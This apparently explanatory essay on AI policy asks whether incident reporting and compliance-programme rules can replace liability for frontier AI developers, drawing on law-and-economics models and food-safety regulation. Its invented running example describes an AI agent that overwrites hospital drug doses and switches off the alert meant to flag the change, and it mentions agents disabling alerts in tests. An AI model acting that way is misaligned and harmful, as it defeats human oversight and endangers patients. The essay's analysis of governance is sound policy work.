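# Can reporting and compliance rules replace liability in governing AI safety programmes?

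## What are reporting rules, compliance programmes and liability?

Governments have three main legal tools for making a company careful with a dangerous product. A compliance rule requires the company to run a safety programme, with its own written rules, staff and procedures for finding and reducing the product's dangers. A reporting duty requires it to tell a regulator or the public about risks, tests or incidents. Liability requires it to pay for harm it has caused, or to stop causing it, and the people harmed enforce this through the courts. Aviation and medicine operate under some mixture of these.

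Recent laws on advanced AI rely mostly on safety programmes and reporting. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. They must also report the most serious incidents to the state. A year earlier, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that relied much more on liability. People disagree about whether safety programmes and reporting can replace liability.

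### One incident under three instruments

In an invented case, a developer named Tarn sells an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. A contractor installs the agent in a hospital pharmacy. While trying to clear an error, the agent overwrites a table of drug doses and switches off the alert that would have flagged the change. Eleven patients receive wrong doses and two die. Four months earlier, a Tarn engineer had seen the agent switch off alerts in testing. The engineer had written a memo proposing a fix that would delay the launch, but management launched on schedule.

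A safety programme is meant to find faults early, and Tarn's own staff learned of this one well before anyone died. Tarn was also the first to decide whether it had broken a rule. Its published framework promises that senior staff will review any test in which an agent interferes with monitoring. Senior staff reviewed the memo and then released the product, so on paper Tarn complied. The families receive nothing under this instrument. Tarn spends money early, on salaries and testing, and pays a fine to the state if a regulator later finds a breach.

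The reporting duty takes effect after the deaths, or earlier if the law covers test results. Tarn's logs show an agent switching off an alert. If Tarn's staff judge that this is a reportable incident, they notify the regulator within a fixed time (15 days in California), and the regulator decides whether the report was required, on time and complete. Again, any fine goes to the state, but other developers can learn of the fault and check their own agents within weeks. However, Tarn cannot see what happened to the patients, and the hospital cannot see the logs. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this detection asymmetry, in which the developer holds nearly all the early evidence, cannot tell whether harm followed, and has the least incentive of anyone to report.

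Liability depends on the families finding out that an AI system was involved and suing. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) records comments from civil-society groups that people harmed by an AI system may not know one was involved. If the families do sue, their lawyers obtain the engineer's memo through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. A judge or jury then decides whether Tarn was at fault. If it was, Tarn or its insurer pays the families, perhaps years after the deaths.

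What the families have to prove depends on the kind of liability. Under *negligence*, Tarn pays if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, lists the reasons such a claim can fail for AI agents: the harm must often have been foreseeable, several companies stand between the developer and the victim, and courts have no settled standard of reasonable care in AI development. The memo would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable, but it would help less in separating Tarn's responsibility from the contractor's. Under *strict liability*, Tarn pays whether or not it took care, so the memo hardly matters and the argument is mostly about causation.

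The claimant's own fault can also matter. The patients did nothing wrong, but if the hospital sued for its own losses, Tarn would point out that the pharmacy had dropped its manual check. Haykel notes that in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a claimant who bears even one per cent of the fault recovers nothing. A win may also be worth little if Tarn is *judgment-proof*, meaning it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Such a company has less to fear from a lawsuit than the size of the harm would suggest.

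A *safe harbour* protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions, such as publishing a framework or passing an audit. *Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law, and it can take away the right to sue under state law altogether. Even without either, a company can already use its compliance as evidence that it took reasonable care, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. Tarn can tell a jury that it followed its framework, and the jury can read the memo and disagree. With a full safe harbour, the families' claim would fail before a jury weighed the memo.

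### What a reporting system has to do

For Tarn's report to prevent a second incident at another hospital, six things have to happen in order:

1. Tarn detects the event.
2. Tarn classifies it as reportable.
3. Tarn reports it truthfully, in full and on time.
4. The regulator reads the report.
5. The regulator checks it against something other than Tarn's word.
6. The regulator acts, by warning others, ordering a change or imposing a penalty.

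The system fails if any one step fails. If each of the six steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the system would succeed about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The steps are not really independent, because one company performs half of them, so the figure only illustrates how quickly small chances of failure add up.

Automated monitoring already misses some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Some harms are so diffuse that the developer's monitors may never detect them.

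How an event is classified depends on the legal definition. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" mostly requires that harm has occurred, so if a nurse had caught the wrong doses in time, Tarn would probably have had nothing to report. Definitions built around single events also miss harm that accumulates. Gomez and colleagues tested eight escalation criteria on ten documented cases, including the sexualised deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of roughly 6,700 images an hour. No single image scored as severe. The case qualified for escalation only because the criteria allowed assessors to group related events, a provision they find missing from both the EU and the Californian rules. The test covered ten cases and relied heavily on judgement, so it shows that such gaps exist but does not measure how often they matter.

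Reporting rules require companies to tell the truth even when it is against their interest. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) favour reporting, but warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers may misreport by accident or on purpose, and that they have reputations to protect and legal exposure to limit. *Self-reporting* is an arrangement in which the regulated company is the main or only source of the information. *Under-reporting* is the gap between the events that companies should have reported and those they did report. A regulator that depends on self-reporting cannot easily measure that gap.

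The government's steps require money and people who understand the material. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), California's expert working group named finding the resources to monitor reports and defining an "adverse event" as likely difficulties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, which would reduce reliance on the company's account. Sidhu and colleagues observe that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk.

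Letting more people report would partly remedy the weak early steps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that US aviation systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One central system supplies most of those reports, but at least ten others contribute. A bird strike is easier to notice than a chatbot's bad advice, but if a nurse or a contractor could report the Tarn incident directly, the regulator would not have to rely on Tarn to learn about it.

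Wei and Heim also explain why one reporting system rarely works for both learning and accountability. A regulator that wants to learn from companies' mistakes needs companies to volunteer them, but the prospect of punishment gives companies a reason to keep quiet. Since "reporting" can mean a system for either purpose, a claim that is true of one kind may be false of the other.

### The argument against relying on reporting

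Critics of safety-programme laws rarely set their argument out in full. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows:

1. Safety-programme laws leave much of a programme's content to the company.
2. A company can therefore comply without making its product safer.
3. Regulators learn about risks and incidents mainly from the company.
4. Reporting is costly to the company, so it reports less than it should.
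5. A company that does not pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent harm beyond what the rules spell out.
6. Healthcare and other industries that have relied on such programmes and on self-reporting show these failures in practice.
7. Therefore reporting and compliance rules are insufficient without liability.

Several of the critics hold this weak form of the argument. On premises 1 and 2, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) says the Californian law provides "disclosure of intentions" where the risks call for verified compliance. Weil and Arnold argue for premise 5 by analogy with climate policy. The science of warming has been reasonably clear for decades, but knowledge alone did not change what fossil-fuel companies found profitable, whereas a carbon price would have. They see liability as playing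 the same role for AI, and think the case for it is strongest for extreme risks and for harm to third parties, such as Tarn's patients, who never had a contract with the developer. The analogy supports the claim that information alone does not change incentives, but it leaves open whether fines, or customers who read the reports, could change them enough.

Premises 1 to 6 don't establish the strong form's conclusion that reporting without liability makes accountability *worse*. A weak rule may still be better than no rule, since a regulator who hears of half the incidents knows more than one who hears of none. The strong form also needs the premise that reporting and compliance rules displace liability, or stop legislators from creating it, and that this removes more accountability than the reports add.

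Reporting and compliance rules could displace liability by statute, through a safe harbour or preemption, or in court, if juries take extensive compliance records as proof of care. They could also displace it politically. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, feared that legislators would read the working group's near-silence on liability as a sign that any new liability bill would be vetoed. In NTIA's record, the comment closest to the strong form comes from The Future Society, a policy organisation, which warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to evade liability. That worry is about motives, and about audits more than incident reports. NTIA itself states only the weak form, that such measures do not replace appropriate liability rules.

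### The case for reporting

Defenders of reporting first argue that it can alert regulators before harm occurs. A duty to disclose test results would have given a regulator the substance of the engineer's memo four months before the deaths. Liability can also prevent harm, because companies want to avoid paying damages, but only if they expect to be sued and lose. Stein and Harris, who want more liability, concede that courts may take from a few years to more than a decade to settle how it applies to AI.

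Reporting also lets people outside a dispute learn from an incident. A lawsuit over Tarn's agent might end in a confidential settlement from which no other developer learns anything. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) cites social media as a warning. Social media platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, and policymakers knew little about those harms until a crisis forced them to react. A regulator can also act on a report when no one has sued, which matters most when victims do not know what harmed them.

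Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that companies facing large claims buy insurance, so insurers end up deciding which precautions to demand and what to charge for taking risks. Insurers did this badly in cybersecurity. Companies had no duty to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. They relied on questionnaires and set most premiums by a client's revenue or sector, so clients got little discount for better security. Insurers were unprepared for a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled. Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept findings out of the record for fear of litigation. Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability for many AI risks to run into the same problems, and want mandatory reporting first to build the data. Their argument draws only on the cybersecurity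 market, and they accept that liability can be useful for some AI risks.

The two instruments also affect each other. Reports can help victims sue. NTIA notes that they help people trace what caused an injury, and Haykel adds that published practices would give courts a standard of reasonable care. But the threat of a lawsuit may discourage reporting. Kolt and colleagues worry that a duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously, and suggest a safe harbour for companies that take part in reporting. A contributor to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, suggests that product liability for software may make it harder for companies to collect incident records themselves. Others expect liability to encourage reporting. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a representative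 of The Future Society argues that a company that joined a reporting scheme, learned from it and made improvements would have documented proof of its diligence.

If the defenders are right, the strong form is hard to defend. The weak form could still hold, because Tarn may have no reason to delay a profitable launch even if its reports arrive early and other developers learn a great deal from them. Whether the weak form holds depends on premise 5 and on what Tarn's managers would have done with the memo if they had expected to pay damages for the deaths.

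## When does economic theory say reporting can replace liability?

Economists judge a safety law by how much care it leads a company to take. They consider the right amount to be the point at which one more dollar of precaution would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). A company that keeps the profit from a risky launch and bears none of the harm will stop short of that point. Liability gives the company a reason to take more care, while a safety standard orders it to. A reporting duty does neither, so the company takes more care only if somebody acts on the information or if the disclosure itself would cost the company money. Most of the theory compares liability with safety standards, so applying it to reporting requires a further inference.

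### Shavell's four considerations

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984) names four considerations that determine the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would escape a lawsuit, and what each instrument costs to administer. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), models the first three mathematically.

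In the model, a company spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society does best when the company minimises x + p(x)h. A company that faces only liability instead minimises x + p(x)·k·min(h, y), where k is the chance that victims sue and y is the company's assets. It therefore takes care as if the harm were only k·min(h, y). With $300 million in assets and a 50% chance of a lawsuit, a company facing a possible $10 billion harm takes only as much care as if the harm were $150 million.

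Regulation has a different weakness. The regulator cannot see each company's h, so it sets one standard for everyone, based on the average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

Shavell's theory allows regulation to replace liability when victims are unlikely to sue or the company could pay only a small part of the damage. In his numerical example, the harm an accident would do ranges from $10,000 to $100,000 across companies. If the companies have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone does better than a regulatory standard alone. The same is true at $70,000 and 65%, but at $60,000 and 50% the standard does better. In the first two cases, using both is better still, and the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous companies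 above the minimum. In the third case, liability adds nothing to a well-chosen standard.

**Knowledge of the risk.** Liability lets the company decide how much care to take, which is an advantage when the company knows the most about the risk. Tarn's engineer, for example, had watched the agent switch off alerts, while no official had. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear power, reports that economic analyses tend to find AI developers are the "least-cost avoiders", meaning the parties that can prevent harm most cheaply. But a government may know better than any developer how close a terrorist group is to building a biological weapon. Shavell extends the model to such cases and finds that a standard can work better than liability if companies badly underestimate a risk that the regulator understands.

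*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, argues that AI's possible harms are too unpredictable for liability to make developers account for them properly. Regulators face a similar problem, since they cannot write a precise standard against a harm they do not foresee. They could, however, refuse to approve a model until its developer produced better evidence.

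Reporting matters most for this consideration. If truthful reports revealed how dangerous each company's product was, the regulator could set a separate standard for each company, and the main defect of regulation in Shavell's model would disappear. This is the best theoretical case for replacing liability with reporting, but it assumes that the regulator learns the truth and can order a change. If a regulator had received the engineer's memo but had no power to delay the launch, Tarn's incentives would have barely changed.

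**Ability to pay.** The judgment-proof problem affects large firms too. Shavell points out that even a large firm's capacity for harm is often great compared with its assets. A large developer could compensate the families of eleven hospital patients, but no developer could pay for a pandemic that its model had helped someone start. Ordinary damages therefore deter least when the harm is largest, which is awkward for Weil and Arnold's view that the case for liability is strongest for extreme risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong empirical support for the judgment-proof problem from environmental liability, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. A premium that reflects a company's risk makes it pay for that risk every year, although insurance does not give it more to lose in an accident. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has no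 reason to insure against damages it would never have to pay.

**Escaping a lawsuit.** Victims may not sue if the harm appears years later, has several possible causes, or is spread so thinly that no one person finds a claim worthwhile. Shavell's example is a lung cancer that might have come from the patient's workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither. Some AI harms look similar. If a million users each receive slightly bad financial advice, probably none of them will sue. The model treats the chance of a lawsuit as fixed, but victims could learn what had happened to them from a public incident report, and more of them might then sue. In that case, reporting would make liability work better. A confidential report to a regulator would not have this effect.

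**Administrative cost.** Shavell sees administrative cost as an underlying advantage of liability, because courts and lawyers cost money only after harm has occurred, while a regulator costs money every year. This advantage is probably smaller for frontier AI than for most activities, because there are few developers to supervise and a lawsuit over what caused a model's behaviour would be expensive. Incident reports also share some of this advantage, because a company writes one only when something has gone wrong.

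Shavell tentatively suggests that existing law roughly follows these considerations. Liability mostly governs everyday accidents, such as a felled tree landing on a neighbour's garage, where the person responsible knows the risk, can usually pay and is easy to identify. Regulation plays a much larger part where harm could be enormous or hard to trace, as with nuclear accidents, asbestos and drug side effects. Frontier AI is more like these cases, particularly drugs, than like everyday accidents. But drug makers face both regulation and lawsuits. Shavell notes that the same is true of most risky activities, and that complying with regulations does not generally protect a company from liability.

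### When nobody knows what the court will require

Shavell's argument for using both instruments depends on companies that might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) give an argument that applies even to a rich company whose victims always sue. Under a negligence rule, when the company chooses its precautions, it does not know how much care a court will later demand.

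In an earlier working paper with the same title, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) distinguish two ways that extra precaution saves such a company money. It makes accidents less frequent or less severe, and it makes a court less likely to find the company negligent if an accident happens. An example with invented figures shows why the company may take either too much or too little care. Suppose it is already taking the right amount, so that a further $1 million of precaution would cut expected harm by $1 million. Expected harm is $20 million, and the company thinks a court would find it negligent half the time.

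The extra $1 million saves the company $500,000 by reducing harm, since it expects to pay for only half of that harm. If courts are hard to predict, the spending might also lower the chance of a negligence finding by only one percentage point, which is worth $200,000. The total saving of $700,000 is less than the $1 million spent, so the company will take less care than it should. If courts apply a familiar standard, the same spending might lower that chance by ten points, which is worth $2 million. The total saving is then $2.5 million, so the company will take more care than it should in order to avoid a negligence finding.

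A regulatory minimum raises the company's care in both situations, because the company assumes that no court will accept less than the minimum. That helps when the company would otherwise take too little care and makes matters worse when it would take too much. Regulation and liability are therefore complements when the court's standard is very uncertain. Kolstad and colleagues give the example of genetic engineering, then a new technology. AI seems to fit as well, since Haykel observes that courts have no settled standard of reasonable care for AI development. In a comment on the 1990 article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) complete the proof by adding a mild assumption.

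In this model, the best minimum is generally lower than the right amount of care, because liability gives companies a reason to do more than the minimum. If legislators later took away the right to sue, a minimum that was sensible alongside lawsuits would be too low, and companies would have little reason to exceed it.

Kolstad and colleagues also say that regulation should stand alone when a successful lawsuit is impossible. They suggest this could happen with a harm so new that its victims and consequences are unclear, though people suspect it could be catastrophic, or with a loss so small that each victim hardly notices it. Both descriptions fit some AI risks. But a duty to report incidents is much weaker than the stand-alone regulation in their model, which is a binding safety standard set at the full amount of care that society needs and enforced with certainty.

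A reporting law could still improve care in this model if, as Haykel suggests, published safety practices gave courts a standard to apply. Developers could then guess what a court would expect, and they would take more care, though they could take too much if courts became very predictable.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer make a theoretical case for letting regulation displace lawsuits more often. A new product may benefit society far more than it benefits its inventor, and the inventor may not sell it for fear of being wrongly held liable. They propose that the government find out in advance how risky firms are and set safety standards accordingly. Compliance would reduce a firm's penalties in some situations and remove its liability in others. The argument is strongest where the regulator can tell safe firms from dangerous ones before anything goes wrong. If the regulator learns about AI developers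 mainly from the developers themselves, its ability to do this depends on whether they tell the truth.

### When a company will report on itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked how a government should treat companies that admit to harmful acts. A company will confess only if confessing costs it no more than the fine it expects if it stays silent. Suppose a regulator catches one offender in five and fines it $100 million. The expected fine is $20 million, so the regulator can offer to fine any company that confesses $20 million. The company has as much reason as before to avoid the offence, and the regulator saves the cost of an investigation. Kaplow and Shavell also count it as an advantage that the company faces a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

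A company that confesses under this scheme still pays for what it did, so honest reporting does not weaken deterrence. That payment is the main difference between this scheme and a reporting law without liability, under which a company that reports an incident promptly may owe nothing for the incident itself.

An illustrative calculation shows how large the penalty for silence must be to make a company report an incident. Reporting costs the company r, which includes lost customers, staff time and any lawsuits that follow. If the company stays silent, someone discovers the incident with probability q, and the company then still bears r, plus a penalty F. It reports if r is no greater than q(r + F), so F must be at least r(1 − q)/q.

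If r is $50 million and the chance of discovery, q, is 20%, the penalty, F, must be at least $200 million. If q is 50%, F must be at least $50 million. SB 53 allows a penalty of at most $1 million for a single violation, and at that level q would have to exceed about 98%.

By the same formula, with a $1 million penalty and a 20% chance of discovery, the company reports only incidents that cost it $250,000 or less to disclose. It would regularly report minor incidents and withhold serious ones. A regulator that counted reports would miss the problem, and might even conclude that the system was working well.

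Customers and investors may punish a cover-up more harshly than the original incident, and F should include that extra loss. The possibility that an employee will talk to a journalist raises q. Some managers also obey the law without calculating whether it is in the company's interest. The calculation shows that a $1 million fine adds very little incentive to report a costly incident, so honest reporting depends almost entirely on these other pressures. Because those pressures exist, it doesn't imply that developers will hide every serious incident.

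### Whether prevention is worth paying for

A company that reports everything may still take too little care. In a second illustrative case, a precaution costing $10 million would cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 3% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $30 million to $10 million, so society would gain $20 million from spending $10 million. Whether the company buys the precaution depends on how much of that $20 million it receives.

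| What the company faces if the harm occurs | Expected saving from the precaution | Does it pay $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, and enough money to pay | $20 million | Yes |
| Full liability, but only $300 million in assets | $6 million | No |
| A certain fine of $1 million | $20,000 | No |
| A truthful report that costs it $50 million | $1 million | No |

The last row connects the two examples. Suppose the penalty for not reporting is high enough that the company always reports. Each incident then costs it r, or $50 million, so a precaution that makes the incident two percentage points less likely saves it only $1 million. The regulator would have complete information, but the company would still skip a precaution worth twice its price. A report would have to cost the company at least $500 million for the cost of disclosure alone to justify the precaution. This supports the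 critics' fifth premise, that a company which does not pay for harm has too little reason to prevent it.

Liability passes the test only under favourable conditions. A company needs at least $500 million in assets before the precaution pays for itself. Even a company with unlimited money would skip it if the chance of victims suing and winning were below half. Compulsory insurance could give the company with $300 million a reason to take the precaution. If it had to carry $1 billion of cover, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the precaution would cut its premium by about $20 million. But the insurer would have to know whether the company had taken the precaution, and Schwarcz and Wolff found that cybersecurity insurers were poor at judging companies' precautions.

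A direct order to take the precaution would work for every company in the table, whatever its assets and whether or not anyone sued, provided the regulator knew about the precaution and checked that the company had taken it. Reporting can give the regulator that knowledge, especially if companies must disclose test results before launch. Theory therefore supports replacing liability most strongly where companies have a duty to report and the regulator has the power to order precautions and inspect them.

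### How liability can discourage reporting

Both calculations assume that the company's knowledge of its own product is fixed, and the first also assumes that r is fixed. Liability can change both that knowledge and r. For example, reports can help victims sue. If reporting adds $100 million in expected damages to the original $50 million, and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty needed to make silence unprofitable rises from $200 million to $600 million.

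Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, applied this kind of reasoning to companies liable for their employees' crimes. A company that monitors its staff deters some crimes, but it also uncovers others and so makes its own punishment more likely. If the second effect is larger, a heavier penalty can lead the company to monitor less.

The same thing could happen with AI testing. In another invented example, a free test would let a developer lower the chance of a $1 billion harm from 3% to 2%. The test would also leave a record, like the Tarn engineer's memo, that raised the victims' chance of winning a lawsuit from 30% to 60%. The developer would expect to pay $9 million in damages without the test (3% × 30% × $1 billion) and $12 million with it (2% × 60% × $1 billion). Testing would therefore leave the developer worse off, even though it would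 reduce expected harm by $10 million.

The result depends on how much the record helps victims win. If they would win 60% of the time without it, testing saves the developer $6 million, so liability encourages testing. Strict liability should therefore discourage testing less than negligence does, because victims do not need the record to prove fault, though they may still need it to prove that the model caused the harm. Legislators could also reduce the damages owed by companies that test and report, an approach that Arlen and Reinier Kraakman later developed as "mixed regimes". In this example, a reduction of slightly more than 25% would make the test worth running.

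## How can a company satisfy a safety rule without becoming safer?

A regulator that doesn't know which precautions to order can instead tell a company to study the dangers of its own product, write a plan for reducing them and follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this *management-based regulation*. For example, SB 53 makes developers publish a safety framework but leaves most of the content to them.

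Technology-based and performance-based rules are older than management-based ones. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or a method, such as a lock that stops any AI agent from switching off a drug alert without a pharmacist's approval. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum number of wrong doses per million prescriptions, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. A management-based rule would require Tarn to list the ways its agent could hurt patients and explain what it planned to do about them.

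### Why regulators let companies write the plan

Performance-based rules work only if the regulator can measure the result cheaply, and technology-based rules work only if companies are similar and their technology changes slowly, so that one instruction suits them all. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation is most justified when neither condition holds.

Meat inspection is one example. US inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but plants sometimes have to ship meat before the results arrive. Plants also differ too much for the government to prescribe the same equipment for all. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant lists what could go wrong at every stage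 of production and identifies the points where it can control those hazards. It then sets a limit for each point and records whether it stayed within the limit. The USDA can inspect the plan and the records, but a plant can start using the plan without approval.

Frontier AI seems to meet neither condition, because catastrophes are too rare for a regulator to judge a developer by counting them, and a precaution designed for one model may not suit the next. Cost is a common reason for not approving plans in advance, but it is a weaker reason for AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was short of money, checked fish processors' plans only after they were in use, while its better-funded Canadian counterpart approved them beforehand. Reviewing the plans of a few frontier developers would cost far less than reviewing those of thousands of food companies, although each review would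 be harder.

Coglianese and Lazer model a company's response as two decisions. The company first decides whether to make a serious plan, knowing the cost of planning and the expected penalty for not planning. Planning then reveals M, the profit or loss from carrying out the plan. If M is negative, the company will carry out the plan only if the loss is smaller than P₂, the penalty it expects for not doing so. If Tarn's fix would cost $5 million in delayed sales and P₂ is $500,000, Tarn will launch on schedule however good its plan is.

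Sometimes the law needs to enforce only the planning. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but does not require them to follow their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably because those projects saved money. Enforcing only the planning would not have helped with Tarn's fix, which did not save money. Coglianese and Lazer think companies most often have too little reason to plan properly or to carry out the plan, so the regulator has to check both.

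Enforcing only the second step can discourage companies from planning. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the company $1 million. The company expects to gain $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the company to make it at a cost of $2 million. The company now expects to lose $100,000, so it will not plan. The companies Arlen describes had a similar reason to stop monitoring their staff.

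### Seven kinds of loophole

A loophole lets a company obey a law while defeating its purpose. A company that falsifies its records is simply breaking the law. A safety-programme law can contain at least seven kinds of loophole, which Tarn could use as follows:

1. Narrow scope. The law covers only models above a certain size, and Tarn runs its pharmacy agent on a smaller one.
2. High reporting thresholds. Tarn must report any accident that kills ten people, and its agent has killed two.
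3. Duties that depend on what the company knows. Tarn must disclose every hazard it knows about, so a manager cancels the tests that might find one.
4. Standards that the company sets and can rewrite. Tarn promises not to release an agent that disables alerts in more than 1% of tests, then raises the limit to 5% when the agent scores 3%.
5. Confidentiality. Tarn sends its test results to the regulator as a trade secret, so the hospital never sees them.
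6. No outside check. Tarn certifies that it has completed its safety review, and nobody asks to see the review.
7. Penalties below the cost of compliance. Delaying the launch would cost $40 million and the largest possible fine is $1 million, so Tarn budgets for the fine.

Most of these provisions have a legitimate purpose. Without a threshold, a regulator might receive more reports than it could read. Some test results would help an attacker if a developer published them. A developer that could never revise its framework would have to keep using tests designed for obsolete models.

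Closing one loophole can also push companies toward another. If legislators raise the penalty for ignoring a known hazard, a company has more reason not to look for hazards. They could then require particular tests, so that failing to look would be a violation. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that detailed requirements take away the flexibility that made management-based regulation attractive. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a plant's operating instructions must cover, including emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. Massachusetts asks companies for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. An inspector can check compliance with the federal list much more easily, but a similar list for AI models would soon go out of date.

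### Bad plans and better results in food safety

The early record of HACCP shows how hard it is to check a company's plan. The FDA could inspect each fish processor only once a year, and the inspector looked at a single product line. During about half of these visits the line was not running, so the inspector saw only paperwork. Three years after the programme began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules.

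The USDA had inspectors in meat and poultry plants all the time, but they could mostly judge only whether workers were following the plant's safety plan. Few had the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas. When the USDA examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 of those plants, the analysis of hazards was incomplete.

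If its analysis is incomplete, a plant can follow its plan perfectly and still miss the hazard that makes people ill. A company may also leave a hazard out deliberately. The main reason to let companies write their own plans is that they can spot hazards an inspector would miss, but as Coglianese and Lazer observe, those are also the hazards a company can most easily keep to itself.

Yet food seems to have become safer. After HACCP began, the USDA found *Salmonella* roughly 10% to 60% less often, depending on the type of meat. Illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria that federal health officials track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Neither comparison has a control group, so other changes may explain some or all of the improvement. Even so, the figures are some evidence that a safety programme full of gaps can still be useful.

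But the USDA also tested meat for bacteria against set limits, so a plant with an impressive plan could still get into trouble if its meat was contaminated. An AI regulator has no comparable test for the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. It could count smaller failures, such as how often agents switch off alerts, but only if it could see developers' logs or run its own tests.

### Cosmetic compliance

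Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that American law encourages empty safety programmes by rewarding companies for having a programme. A company can easily copy the outward signs of a good compliance programme, such as a code of conduct, training sessions and a hotline. A court that examines the programme after something has gone wrong will struggle to tell whether it ever worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore adopt a programme, reduce its penalties and carry on as before. Law-abiding companies may also waste money on these features, because they need them to protect themselves in court.

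Her main example is the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, which the US Sentencing Commission adopted in 1991. A judge calculates a base fine and multiplies it by between 0.05 and 4, depending on how culpable the company was. An "effective" compliance programme can reduce the fine by up to 60%. Some people in the compliance business called the guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991".

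Similarly, an employer can defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure. Krawiec found that some lower courts treated a written policy as enough to show reasonable care, though the Supreme Court never said it was. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of a Tennessee state agency that had an anti-harassment policy, a two-hour training session and a complaints procedure that the employee had not used.

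Krawiec found only three large studies that tested whether programmes like those in the sentencing guidelines reduce lawbreaking, and none found that they do. One examined actions that four federal agencies had taken against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980. The most recent, by McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, found that companies whose programmes had more of the recommended features committed more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law, which are the kind most likely to involve managers. The researchers suspected that some companies were using their programmes as window-dressing. But companies already in trouble also have more reason to adopt a programme, so the violations may have come first.

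Arlen and Kraakman defend these rewards, arguing that penalties should be lower so that companies are not worse off for monitoring themselves. This is a good reason to reward a company for finding and reporting a problem, but a weaker reason to reward it for having a programme. A court could reduce Tarn's penalty if the company handed over the engineer's memo promptly, but give no reduction for having a procedure under which senior staff read memos.

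Courts may also be harder to fool than Krawiec suggests. Between 1994 and 2001, only two organisations received a lighter sentence for having an effective programme. Krawiec replies that most sentenced organisations were small companies without such programmes, and that large companies usually settled before trial, with their programmes helping them negotiate. That is plausible, but it makes the reward hard to measure, because nobody sees what the same company would have paid without a programme.

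Krawiec's evidence comes mainly from laws against employee misconduct, such as fraud and harassment. An AI developer's most important safety decisions are usually about its own product, and senior managers make many of them. Her argument about courts probably applies to AI better than her evidence about behaviour, because a judge with no settled standard of care for AI may be tempted to treat a long safety framework as proof of diligence.

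Liability has this problem as well as regulation, at least where victims have to prove negligence. Under strict liability, a cosmetic programme would not reduce the compensation Tarn owed.

### Did promises reduce pollution?

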